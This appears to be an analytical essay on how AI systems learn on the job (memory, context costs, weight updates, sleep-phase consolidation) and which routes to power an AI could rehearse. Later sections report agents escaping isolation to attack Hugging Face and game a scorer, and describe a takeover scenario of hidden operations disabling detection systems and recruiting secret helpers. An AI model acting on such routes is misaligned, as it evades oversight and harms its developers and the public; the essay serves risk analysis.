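The penalty acts like a spring on each weight, and the spring is stiffer where F is higher. If λ is 1 and two weights both move by 0.5, a weight with an F of 10 adds 1.25 to the penalty, while one with an F of 0.1 adds only 0.0125. Training therefore mostly changes weights that the old task hardly used.

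Elastic weight consolidation works best when the old task has a clear end, so that someone can calculate F, the estimate of how much each weight matters to that task. Office work rarely divides up so neatly. The method also restricts more weights with each task, so after many tasks there may be few left that can change freely. Another common remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training and so requires somebody to keep them.

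How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) trained a model on a series of new tasks, then tested it on MMMU, a general benchmark of college-level questions with images. Training on example answers lowered its score from 52.1 to 40.1 per cent, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already tends to give, so it changes the model less. But this is in dispute, as shown by the title of a 2026 paper by Luo, Wang and colleagues, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*.

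### What it costs to keep everything in view

Keeping the whole history in the context window would avoid both retraining and searching through notes. Amodei called the length of the window an engineering problem, and one can roughly estimate how big a problem it is.

For each token in its window, a model stores a key and a value. These are lists of numbers that it uses later to find the token and draw on what it meant. The model keeps a separate pair in every layer, for each of several "heads" that look for different things. The memory needed per token is

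2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, it needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB.

Ten million tokens of work would therefore take up about 3.3 TB, which would fill 41 chips with 80 GB of memory each. The model's weights take up about 140 GB, and thousands of users can share them, but each user's history is private. The written record of Marta's six months, at 12.5 million tokens, would need 4.1 TB, and a screen recording of the same period would need about 590 TB.

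Ten million tokens stored as plain text take up only about 40 MB, which is why notes need so much less memory than a long context. Nearly all of the memory a long context uses goes to keeping the text ready for immediate use. Abbas and colleagues point out that a service running short of memory may cut the context or switch off a safety check.

Newer designs need much less memory. Groups of heads in Llama 3 70B already share keys and values, which cuts the memory needed to store them to an eighth. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that stores a compressed version of the keys and values, and reported that this took 93 per cent less memory than in its previous model. The same reduction would bring the 3.3 TB down to about 0.2 TB. Other models limit most layers to recent text, or store each number with less precision. A method called Cartridges trains a small set of keys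 and values to stand in for a long document.

State-space models such as Mamba replace the growing record with a summary of fixed size, so ten million tokens take up no more memory than ten thousand. But a fixed summary loses detail as the history grows. The model must select what to keep before it is clear what will matter later, which is also why taking good notes is hard.

### Learning within a session

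A large enough window would still be of little use if models couldn't learn from its contents. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of problems that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher score for using fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename the tables, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

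A very capable model might do well without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, with and without its earlier experience, and calculated how much of the possible improvement the experience produced:

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r is the average score, and r_max is the highest possible score. A system that scored 40 out of 100 without its experience and 55 with it would have a gain of 15/60, or 25 per cent.

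The best system did about that well. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window, and its average gain over six kinds of task was 25.4 per cent. Letting models write their own notes mostly made things worse:

| Model | Gain with whole history in context (%) | Gain with model's own notepad (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 |

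Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than systems built specifically for memory. This is a little too strong, because GPT-5.4 gained 20.2 per cent with Mem0, a program that saves and retrieves memories automatically, which is as much as it gained with its whole history in context, though its final scores were somewhat lower with Mem0. The margins of error are also wide. Still, the results give little support to the idea that better ways of storing and retrieving memories will solve the problem.

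Gains varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Sonnet learned quickly to forecast sales and to map radio channels. It gained very little in poker, where the hidden pattern was how its opponents played, or in a set of disease studies, where false leads in the correlations seem to have misled every system. Of the six tasks, poker is the most like a political contest. Agents also tended to stick with early mistakes after feedback had exposed them, much as Gemini kept looking for the Tea in Pokémon.

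These models are now several generations old, and scores on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, show how fast learning within a session can improve. The benchmark puts an agent in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the context.

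Astra's weights stayed the same in both tests, so a better way of handling the context accounted for the last 37 points. This is strong evidence that a frozen model can work out new rules by trial and error. It also weakens any argument that the poor scores of early 2026 show frozen models can't learn.

But the games suit this kind of learning. Their rules don't change, an action has a visible effect almost at once, and nobody in the game is trying to mislead the player. An AI company can also build thousands of similar games for its models to practise on. The rise from 0.5 per cent may therefore reflect practice at exploring games more than a general ability to learn. Astra also loses whatever it works out in one game once that game ends, unless something saves it.

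### Old notes that get in the way

Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that forgetting comes back in another form when a system saves everything in an external store, even though nothing overwrites the old notes. They gave a frozen model, Qwen-Plus, 200 practice tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, and let it store and retrieve its experience throughout. Afterwards they tested it on 100 new tasks of each kind.

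A model in a simulated household had an easier task, putting an object somewhere, such as a bowl on the fridge, and a harder one, putting a *clean* object somewhere. Without any memory, it succeeded at the harder task 54 per cent of the time. This rose to 80.5 per cent when it practised only that task and saved full records of every attempt. When it practised the easier task first, it reached only 71 per cent, because it retrieved records of that task, which didn't include washing the object.

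Short general lessons had the opposite effect. When the model practised only the harder task, they were less useful than full records, and it scored 65.5 per cent. Adding experience of the easier task raised the score to 72 per cent. A detailed record is best when the same task comes up again, but it can mislead when the new task only looks the same. This is a problem for the department's assistant, which needs to remember the exact date of the bursar's deadline without applying it to the finance office in another building.

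*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) helps explain why. When a new task resembles one in memory, agents tend to repeat what they did before, even if it was wrong.

New notes can also keep a model from retrieving useful old ones. In a grid-world game, Hu and colleagues' model first learned a mixture of tasks, such as opening doors and picking things up, and then learned to find objects. When it stored each lesson separately, practice on the mixed tasks raised its score at finding objects by 15 points. But after it learned to find objects, its score on the mixed tasks fell from 75.5 to 65.5, a BWT of −10. The old notes were all still there, but the store had filled up with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and the model kept retrieving that instead.

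Even the 15-point gain, from 32 to 47 per cent, left the model below the 49 per cent it scored with no notes. Hu and colleagues ran each version only twice, so the smaller differences could be chance. They also used only one fairly basic search method, and a better one would probably reduce the crowding.

It might not make the notes more useful, though. *REM* (2026) found that giving coding agents memories of past work left their success rate unchanged, even when the researchers made sure each agent got the right memory. The agents used only about a quarter of the specific names in a full record and about half of those in a summary. The same memories helped middling agents but made the strongest ones worse. Better models may therefore need fewer notes, at least when the notes cover things they could have worked out for themselves. They would still need notes for facts they couldn't work out,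 such as the bursar's deadline.

### Putting experience in the weights

Test-time training changes a model's weights in response to what it encounters in use. Most early versions trained the model briefly on a single problem and then restored the old weights, so the learning didn't last. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) kept the weight changes from one task to the next and compared this directly with keeping experience in context.

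The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: a software project, a set of file-management apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The model made 16 scored attempts at each new task, then learned from those and from further, unscored attempts before moving on. Any improvement in the score therefore had to come from learning on earlier tasks. They repeated the experiment with five different task orders.

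To change the weights, they used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that strengthens whatever the model did in its better-than-average attempts. The changes went into an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so the original model stayed intact. The context version kept records of successful attempts until its allotted space was full. The success rates were:

| Where the model kept its experience | Software (%) | Files (%) | Laboratory (%) | Database (%) | Average (%) |
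|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone helped much more than weight updates alone. Adding weight updates to this version of context brought only another 2.2 points on average and slightly worsened results on the file tasks. Combining the two helped more when the context also included failed attempts, adding 6.3 points and improving the results in all 20 runs. In another method of updating the weights, the model learned from a copy of itself that had seen the feedback. Used alone, this method did slightly worse than no learning.

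With past attempts in their context, the agents stopped looking up things they already knew, which saved time. But they also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database setting, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries to test it.

In one file-management task, an agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people. The agent that learned only from context asked each roommate for $31.25, which would have been right for a bill of $125, and finished without checking. The agent that also changed its weights asked for $29.75 and read its requests back before finishing. It got the task right in all 16 attempts, while the context-only agent got it right in 10 of 16.

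So weight updates seem to have taught the model when to check, which is closer to judgement than to knowledge. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown the extra checks caused the better results. On some database questions, agents checked carefully and still failed. The study also covers only one small model, and a stronger one might notice on its own that an old answer doesn't fit a new bill.

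In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), Anne Harrington and colleagues found that the best way to learn depends on what is changing. According to arxiviq, they compared eight methods on another small model, Qwen3-8B. Some changed the model's instructions, some changed its weights, and others compressed its context. Rewriting the instructions worked quickly, but when the model moved from finance to biology, its score on the finance questions fell by nearly 40 per cent. The model kept its old skills and gained new ones under a method that trained the weights while holding them close to the previous version.

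The same caution was a weakness when facts changed, such as when a company got a new chief executive. The cautious method struggled to replace the old fact, and its score on unrelated facts fell by half. GRPO did better, gaining 6.2 points on the changed facts without lowering its score on unrelated ones. But when the researchers had the model judge the tone of company reports, where the feedback was noisy, GRPO reinforced the model's mistakes and performance collapsed. None of the eight methods looked up the current fact in a document, which would surely be the easiest way to handle a new chief executive.

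Repeated weight updates may also harm a model. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* reports that existing methods of moving experience into the weights, which researchers had mostly tested for only one round, made models progressively worse over several rounds. Experience in the form of general principles lasted better than experience in the form of particular cases.

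### Moving lessons while the model sleeps

Nested Learning, which Google researchers published in November 2025, describes a design meant to avoid this decline. In an ordinary frozen model, the context changes with every token and the weights never change. The paper's experimental model, Hope, adds a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates between those extremes. The fast blocks hold recent information, and the slow ones hold knowledge that should last. For Marta, the fast blocks would hold today's emails, and the slowest would hold how universities work.

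Something still has to move lessons from the fast blocks to the slow ones. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a way to do this in a blog post, which Search Engine Journal explains in some detail. Their model alternates between being awake and being asleep:

1. While awake, the model does its work and keeps new information in its fast memory.
2. When it goes to sleep, it stops taking input. It activates small unused parts of the network, called experts, and places them in the slower blocks.
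3. It trains these experts to reproduce what the fast memory had learned. New facts thus get fresh weights of their own and don't overwrite old ones.
4. It clears the fast memory so that it can use the space again.
5. It then "dreams", generating practice examples by combining experts at random, so that knowledge from different fields mixes. It keeps only the examples that a filter selects as useful for training, and trains on those.

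Steps 2 and 3 address the cause of forgetting directly, because they don't require changing most of the old weights. Dreaming is a kind of replay in which the model makes its own examples.

In tests, the model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another and retained almost all of its ability in the earlier ones, while models using ordinary fine-tuning or in-context learning forgot them. It also learned facts from documents better than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning or with an earlier method in which a model writes its own training data. The researchers also tested it on mathematics and on recall from inputs of up to ten million tokens.

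The test models were small, with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and nobody outside the team has repeated the results. Google hasn't said how much computing each sleep phase takes or whether it plans to use the method in its products. Humans still set the training rules, so the models aren't redesigning themselves. The models learned their facts from documents, not from conversations with users.

A journalist at Search Engine Journal guesses that the filter will favour facts that agree with everything else the model knows. If that is right, it would be a problem for work in a particular office. Marta is useful mostly because she knows how her department differs from others, and the filter might treat those differences as errors. Mistakes would also be easy to correct while they were in the fast memory, but much harder once the model had moved them into its weights.

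### Facts, procedures and judgement

External memory suits local facts, such as the bursar's deadline. A note can hold the exact date, and anyone can correct it if the date changes. The weights are worse at this, partly because researchers have spent so long trying to stop them from forgetting. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question whether a learner should try to retain everything, since doing so can slow the learner down in a changing world. If the bursar moves his deadline from the fifteenth to the tenth, the department wants its assistant to stop using the old date, but a test that still expected "the fifteenth" would count this as forgetting.

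Memory also stores procedures fairly well, particularly when a task recurs in nearly the same form. Context raised the success rate in the simulated laboratory from 15.6 to 53.2 per cent because the agent could follow what had worked before. But the agent may also follow an old procedure where it doesn't apply, as with the unwashed bowl, or leave out the step that would have revealed a mistake.

The evidence for weight updates is strongest for judgement, such as knowing when to check an answer, but even there it is modest. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a comparison by Kion Fallah and colleagues in which weight updates beat in-context learning at following instructions in an adversarial setting. If that holds more generally, it matters for power, because opponents who adapt will make old notes out of date. But the comparison covers only one task, and no study here followed a system through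 anything close to six months of office politics.

Many researchers now expect to combine these methods. *Position* argues for pairing changes to the weights with learning in context, and *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that updates its notes quickly and its weights less often, using selected experiences. The two kinds of learning may also help each other. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, suggests that a model that better identifies its current task can confine changes to the relevant weights.

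None of this shows that lasting learning has to reach the weights. A frozen model with good notes could probably learn most of the facts and many of the procedures in Marta's job. It would have more trouble with judgement, but updating the weights would not by itself fix that. Mirtaheri and colleagues' model improved its habits by making 16 attempts at a time and getting a clear score for each, and Harrington's model collapsed when the scores were noisy. The bursar gives Marta one refusal and no explanation, so a system in her job would have to work out what the refusal meant before it could store the lesson in either notes or weights.

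## Which routes to power can be rehearsed and which must be learned in the world

Unlike Marta, a hacker can often find out within seconds whether an attempt worked and try again on a fresh copy of the same software. Patel's argument that power has to be learned in the world drew on contests closer to Marta's situation, such as elections and court cases. But an AI system seeking power could choose among several routes, some much easier to practise for than others.

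How well a system could prepare depends on how often feedback comes, whether anyone can reset the situation and try again, whether opponents adapt, and how much of the necessary knowledge people have written down. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of whether a system with good general training would also have to learn on the job, by updating its notes or weights, to match capable people.

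| Route | Feedback | Can anyone reset it? | Do opponents adapt? | Written knowledge | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Seconds to hours | Yes | Yes, once they notice | Vast | Unnecessary for a quick break-in, helpful for staying in |
| Persuading strangers | Minutes | Partly, with a new listener each time | Somewhat | Vast | Unnecessary |
| Making money | Seconds in trading, months in business | Only in simulations | Yes, often quickly | Vast, but rivals have it too | Helpful |
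| Running an organisation | Months, and often unclear | No | Some colleagues and rivals do | Little about any one place | Required, unless insiders help |
| Winning political office | Days for polls, years for results | No | Yes | Little about local alliances | Required, unless local allies help |

### How many attempts a lesson takes

Suppose a politician wants to know whether a new tactic wins 55 per cent of elections or only 50 per cent, like the old one. A standard formula gives the number of trials that each tactic needs:

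n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two tactics' success rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of wrongly concluding that equally good tactics differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

For win rates of 55 and 50 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. The politician would have to fight 3,120 elections, half with each tactic, which would take 6,240 years at one every two years. If the new tactic won 80 per cent of the time, n would fall to 36, but the politician would still need 72 elections, which would take 144 years.

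This is a high standard of proof, and a politician could reasonably act on less. After 100 elections with each tactic, the one that wins 55 per cent would be ahead about three times in four. But hardly anyone fights ten elections, let alone 200, and the voters change between elections.

People can't learn to win elections by trial and error alone either. They rely on signals that arrive before the result, such as polls, donations and crowd sizes at meetings. They have mentors who pass on what they learned from other campaigns. Candidates also know a great deal about what people want and resent, most of which they learned outside politics.

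Early signals make it much easier to collect enough trials. For a campaign testing which of two opening lines keeps voters on the phone, every call is a trial, and fifty volunteers could make 3,120 calls in a day or two. The campaign would then know how to keep people on the phone, but would still have much to learn about how to win their votes.

A frozen model has plenty of prior knowledge, because its training data covers more campaigns than any consultant has read about. If given access to polls and call records, it can use them and keep them in its context window or notes. It has a mentor only if someone agrees to be one, although its training data includes many politicians' memoirs. It would probably have most trouble with signals that nobody has labelled, such as a donor suddenly becoming very polite. Sutskever's suspicion that models lack a sense of how things are going matters most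 for these signals.

### Hacking

Hacking is the easiest of the five routes to rehearse, because a developer can restore a network after each attack and have a program check the result.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete another test, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

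A system that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). But attempts on a real company wouldn't be independent, because a failure might alert its security team. The simulated networks were small, and the models started with access to them. AISI acknowledges that the networks also had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results show that a frozen model can carry out a long attack, but not how well it would do against people defending the network.

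Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63 per cent of the challenges rated easy, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 14 to 17 per cent in each of these categories. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category. The ratings are imprecise, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Still, the improvement is large, and it came from training a new model.

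Hacking also takes local knowledge, because every network has its own peculiarities. But an AI system can discover many of them by exploring, and it can keep what it finds in its context window for the few hours it needs. Lasting learning would help more if the system had to stay hidden for months while defenders changed the network.

### Whether the agents in the Hugging Face breach learned

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the findings of a six-day investigation at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They exchanged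 over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents' weights were presumably fixed, so the agents could learn from each other only through the messages. They probably did. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances and sent the results to the others. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, adds that the projects lasted through several agents' "lifetimes". An agent that arrived on 11 July could start from what others had worked out since 8 July.

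Shared messages also let the group divide up its trials. A comparison might take 3,120 attempts, which would be far too many for one agent that runs for only a few days, but 700 agents could finish it with four or five attempts each.

The group was much worse at discovering that it was wrong. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put enormous effort into getting round this check. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the mistake. The messages probably made it more convincing, since each new agent met hundreds of others who already believed it.

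Some of what looks like learning may have another explanation. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, which shows that messages can recruit agents but not that messages make agents more skilled. OpenAI's agents had also been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so they may already have had the habit before the attack. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI agents to read most of the record, and they warn that these agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the attackers worked together.

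The breach is the best evidence so far that frozen models can learn from each other during an operation. But the agents were working with computers, which responded quickly. Seven hundred agents dealing with the bursar would have only one refusal to learn from, however many messages they exchanged.

### Persuading people

People respond more slowly than computers, but a conversation still gives some feedback within minutes, and there is always another stranger to talk to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, compared how well AI models and several groups of people could change strangers' minds about British political issues in typed conversations. The strangers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further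 than elite debaters, a group that included four world champions.

The comparison with professional canvassers is better evidence about experience. The 19 canvassers had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations, which is enough in principle to compare three pairs of tactics that differ by five points. Yet they moved opinion by 6.9 points, only about two more than randomly chosen members of the public, and the AI models moved it 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Canvassers probably speak more often than they type, so the test may have hidden some of their skill. Even so, standard AI models working from a prepared strategy outperformed them without a canvassing career of their own.

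Coaching made little difference either. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's mind, and read what the AI would have said in their place. After about eight hours of this, the debaters did one point better, which could have been chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI also didn't have to discover its strategy of giving people a lot of information, because that came from human researchers' earlier experiments.

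In another experiment, listeners could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had practically disappeared. The effect on donations was also gone. A system that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and remembering what each person had said last time would help. The listeners were also strangers who had volunteered for a survey. A head of department who has relied on the same deputy for years might be much harder to win over.

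### Making money

Traders get fast feedback, but much of it is noise. If a trader makes one trade a day and wins 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 780 trades, or about three years, to distinguish this skill from the known 50 per cent win rate of chance. By then, other traders may have copied the method and removed the profit.

The nearest evidence on trading comes from forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction sites, which often cover unusual events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 rather than current ones. The institute acknowledges this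 and planned a new round with human forecasters for the autumn. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals still led individual AI systems on a different leaderboard.

Matching the best forecasters wouldn't necessarily make anyone rich. *The copier line*, by the pseudonymous writer Dominus (2026), compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the market prices they had seen before answering. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it. If everybody can use the same frozen model, the price already reflects its forecasts. To profit, a trader needs to know or notice something others don't, and learning on the job is one way to do that.

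Prior knowledge can replace some trial and error in business. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans for economic studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results without searching the web. The results appeared only after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra did modestly better than a forecast that used the average result of the other studies. Its typical error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely an outcome varies), about a third lower than that forecast's.

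The models were also less certain about results that turned out to be harder to predict. This may be more useful to a business than the forecasts themselves, because a system can then save its experiments for the questions where its forecasts are least certain. Forecasts were also better when the study was described more fully, which fits the idea that general knowledge works best with some local detail.

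The agents that ran real shops were much less impressive than these forecasts suggest. But a system seeking power could get money without running a good shop. It could sell work it already does well, such as programming, or steal money by hacking. Learning on the job would make it better at business, but it could probably raise some money without that.

### Organisations and elections

If Marta only counted results, at one budget round a year she would need 72 years to distinguish a way of presenting the budget that works 80 per cent of the time from one that works 50 per cent. She learns much faster by guessing at the reasons for each result and asking colleagues. A frozen model could do some of this too, but it would have to retain what it found out until the next year. Somebody has to learn these things on the job, so a system that doesn't needs help from an insider who has.

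Predicting which messages will persuade voters is one part of politics where experience may not help much. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked political professionals and members of the public to predict how well 172 campaign messages would work. The professionals did no better, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), and Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* adds that neither group did much better than chance. We would expect this from the trial counts, since a campaign rarely finds out which message won a vote. But *Politicizing mask-wearing* found that academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven public health messages better than laypeople did, though all the groups overestimated those effects.

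Campaigns deal with this by running experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. That is about 800 people per advertisement, which provides far more feedback than elections give. The experiments helped campaigns choose better advertisements, but the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) notes that most of the benefit went to campaigns with enough money to show them widely.

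A model can even rehearse these experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, where 1 would be perfect, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. Campaigns most want to know the results of experiments outside surveys and the differences between groups, such as men and women, but the predictions were much less accurate for both, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025).

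Choosing political messages is easier to rehearse than Patel's example of Lyndon Johnson suggests. People seem to learn little about it from long experience, and a frozen model with a budget for surveys might do it very well. But Johnson could not have learned from a survey what the South Texas boss wanted in return for his help.

### Taking over with rehearsed skills alone

An AI system might avoid elections and budgets and rely on hacking, programming and persuading strangers. In a scenario Cotra describes, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems meant to detect it. They bring the company's newer, more capable models over to their side. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the agents control the company and its future AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems, and the agents could take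 power by force.

An AI company is a good place for such an attempt, because it has the code, chips and weights that an escaped copy would lack. Cotra thought in August 2026 that leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation within six months. She considered the Hugging Face breach more than halfway from the simple cheating of early 2026 to a full takeover. This is a personal judgement, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance. One reader of her post listed routes to physical power, such as robots, biological weapons and advanced nanotechnology, and doubted that most would be available in six months.

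The later steps in Cotra's story are also harder to rehearse than the break-in. The agents would have to deceive a particular security team for months, while its members shared what they found and changed their methods. The agents in the Hugging Face breach had no practice at this because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

Human helpers could supply knowledge the system lacked. If Marta worked for it, the system wouldn't have to learn about the bursar itself. It could recruit helpers by paying or deceiving them, or find an ambitious politician who wanted a brilliant adviser and asked few questions. But it would then need to judge whom to trust, which is hard to learn from a book. Helpers might also reveal the plan. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that twenty helpers would all keep it secret is 36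 per cent for one year and 13 per cent for two.

Secrecy matters much less if people hand over control willingly. In Nesov's scenario, where AI systems gradually come to run most of industry, thousands of employees would explain local customs to the systems as part of their jobs, so nobody would have to betray anyone. Failing to learn on the job would hinder the systems very little as long as employees kept answering their questions.

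A fast takeover against people's wishes would be easier to stop. Defenders can fix the weakness the attackers used, cut off computers, insist on meeting people in person, and refuse to run a power station for an owner they don't recognise. To keep control, the system would have to deal with these responses for years, and it could not have practised for most of them. It might manage with notes and shared messages, as the agents did for a few days in July. But the defenders would also be learning on the job, and they would already know the people they work with.

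## What pooled learning across many copies would add

When Marta leaves the university, her department loses most of what she knows about the bursar. She can spend two weeks training her successor, but the successor will still need months to get as good. If an AI assistant had learned the same job, the department could pass on its knowledge much faster by copying the assistant. If copies worked in a thousand universities, their developer could in principle collect what all of them had learned and give it to each one.

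Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, traces this advantage to hardware. Knowledge that depends on the quirks of one brain is lost when that brain dies, and passing it on by teaching is slow and difficult. Copies of a digital model are identical, so thousands of them can study different data and share the results by averaging the changes to their weights. Developers already do this during training, when they split the data among many chips and combine the changes at every step. Pooled learning would extend this to copies that spend weeks or months in different jobs before anyone combines what they have learned.

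### One model in every job

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai has to rely on filtered reports. A central "mega-Sundar" could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision its copies took part in, then send out new specialised copies with that knowledge. Patel expects such a company to have almost no miscommunication and to preserve unwritten skills that human organisations lose when people leave. He was writing about systems that could do almost anything a person can, and he was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work.

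In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he added a version that begins with ordinary jobs. Following a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, he imagined agents that learn on the job and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from them in batches. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a general ability to reason and only the knowledge its job required.

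Patel thinks this could produce something like superintelligence even if AI never got better at AI research, because a model with a copy in every job could learn them all, which no person can do. Ilya Sutskever, responding to Patel, thought rapid economic growth was likely but its speed was hard to predict. He said the AI workers might be very efficient, but the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds.

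Pooling could also make up for poor sample efficiency. A reader of Patel's December essay argued that a group of AI systems might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a job and still learn it sooner. 10,000 copies could collect that much data in about a tenth of the time the person would need to collect their own. The reader thought this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

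Elections fall in between. No politician will run in the 3,120 elections needed to compare two tactics that differ by five points. But the United States has roughly half a million elected offices, and a model that advised thousands of local candidates could make that comparison in a year. It would learn what works on average in races for school boards and town councils, which might be of little use in a close Senate race that depended on one political boss in South Texas.

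The copies' weights could stay frozen while they worked. Each copy could keep notes, and the developer could train the next release on the notes from all of them. Patel's hive mind requires that lessons from each copy be collected and shared with the others. A new release every few months would do this, with some delay.

### Ten thousand lessons a week

Suppose 10,000 copies each learn one useful lesson a week. Only a fraction f of the lessons are transferable, meaning that they would also help copies in other workplaces. A share c of the transferable lessons conflict with each other, and the developer throws these out because it can't tell which to trust. The pool then gains

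10,000 × f × (1 − c)

lessons a week. If f is 10 per cent and c is 20 per cent, it gains 800. Other values give very different totals:

| Share of lessons that transfer | 10% of them conflict | 50% conflict | 90% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 900 | 500 | 100 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 2,500 | 500 |

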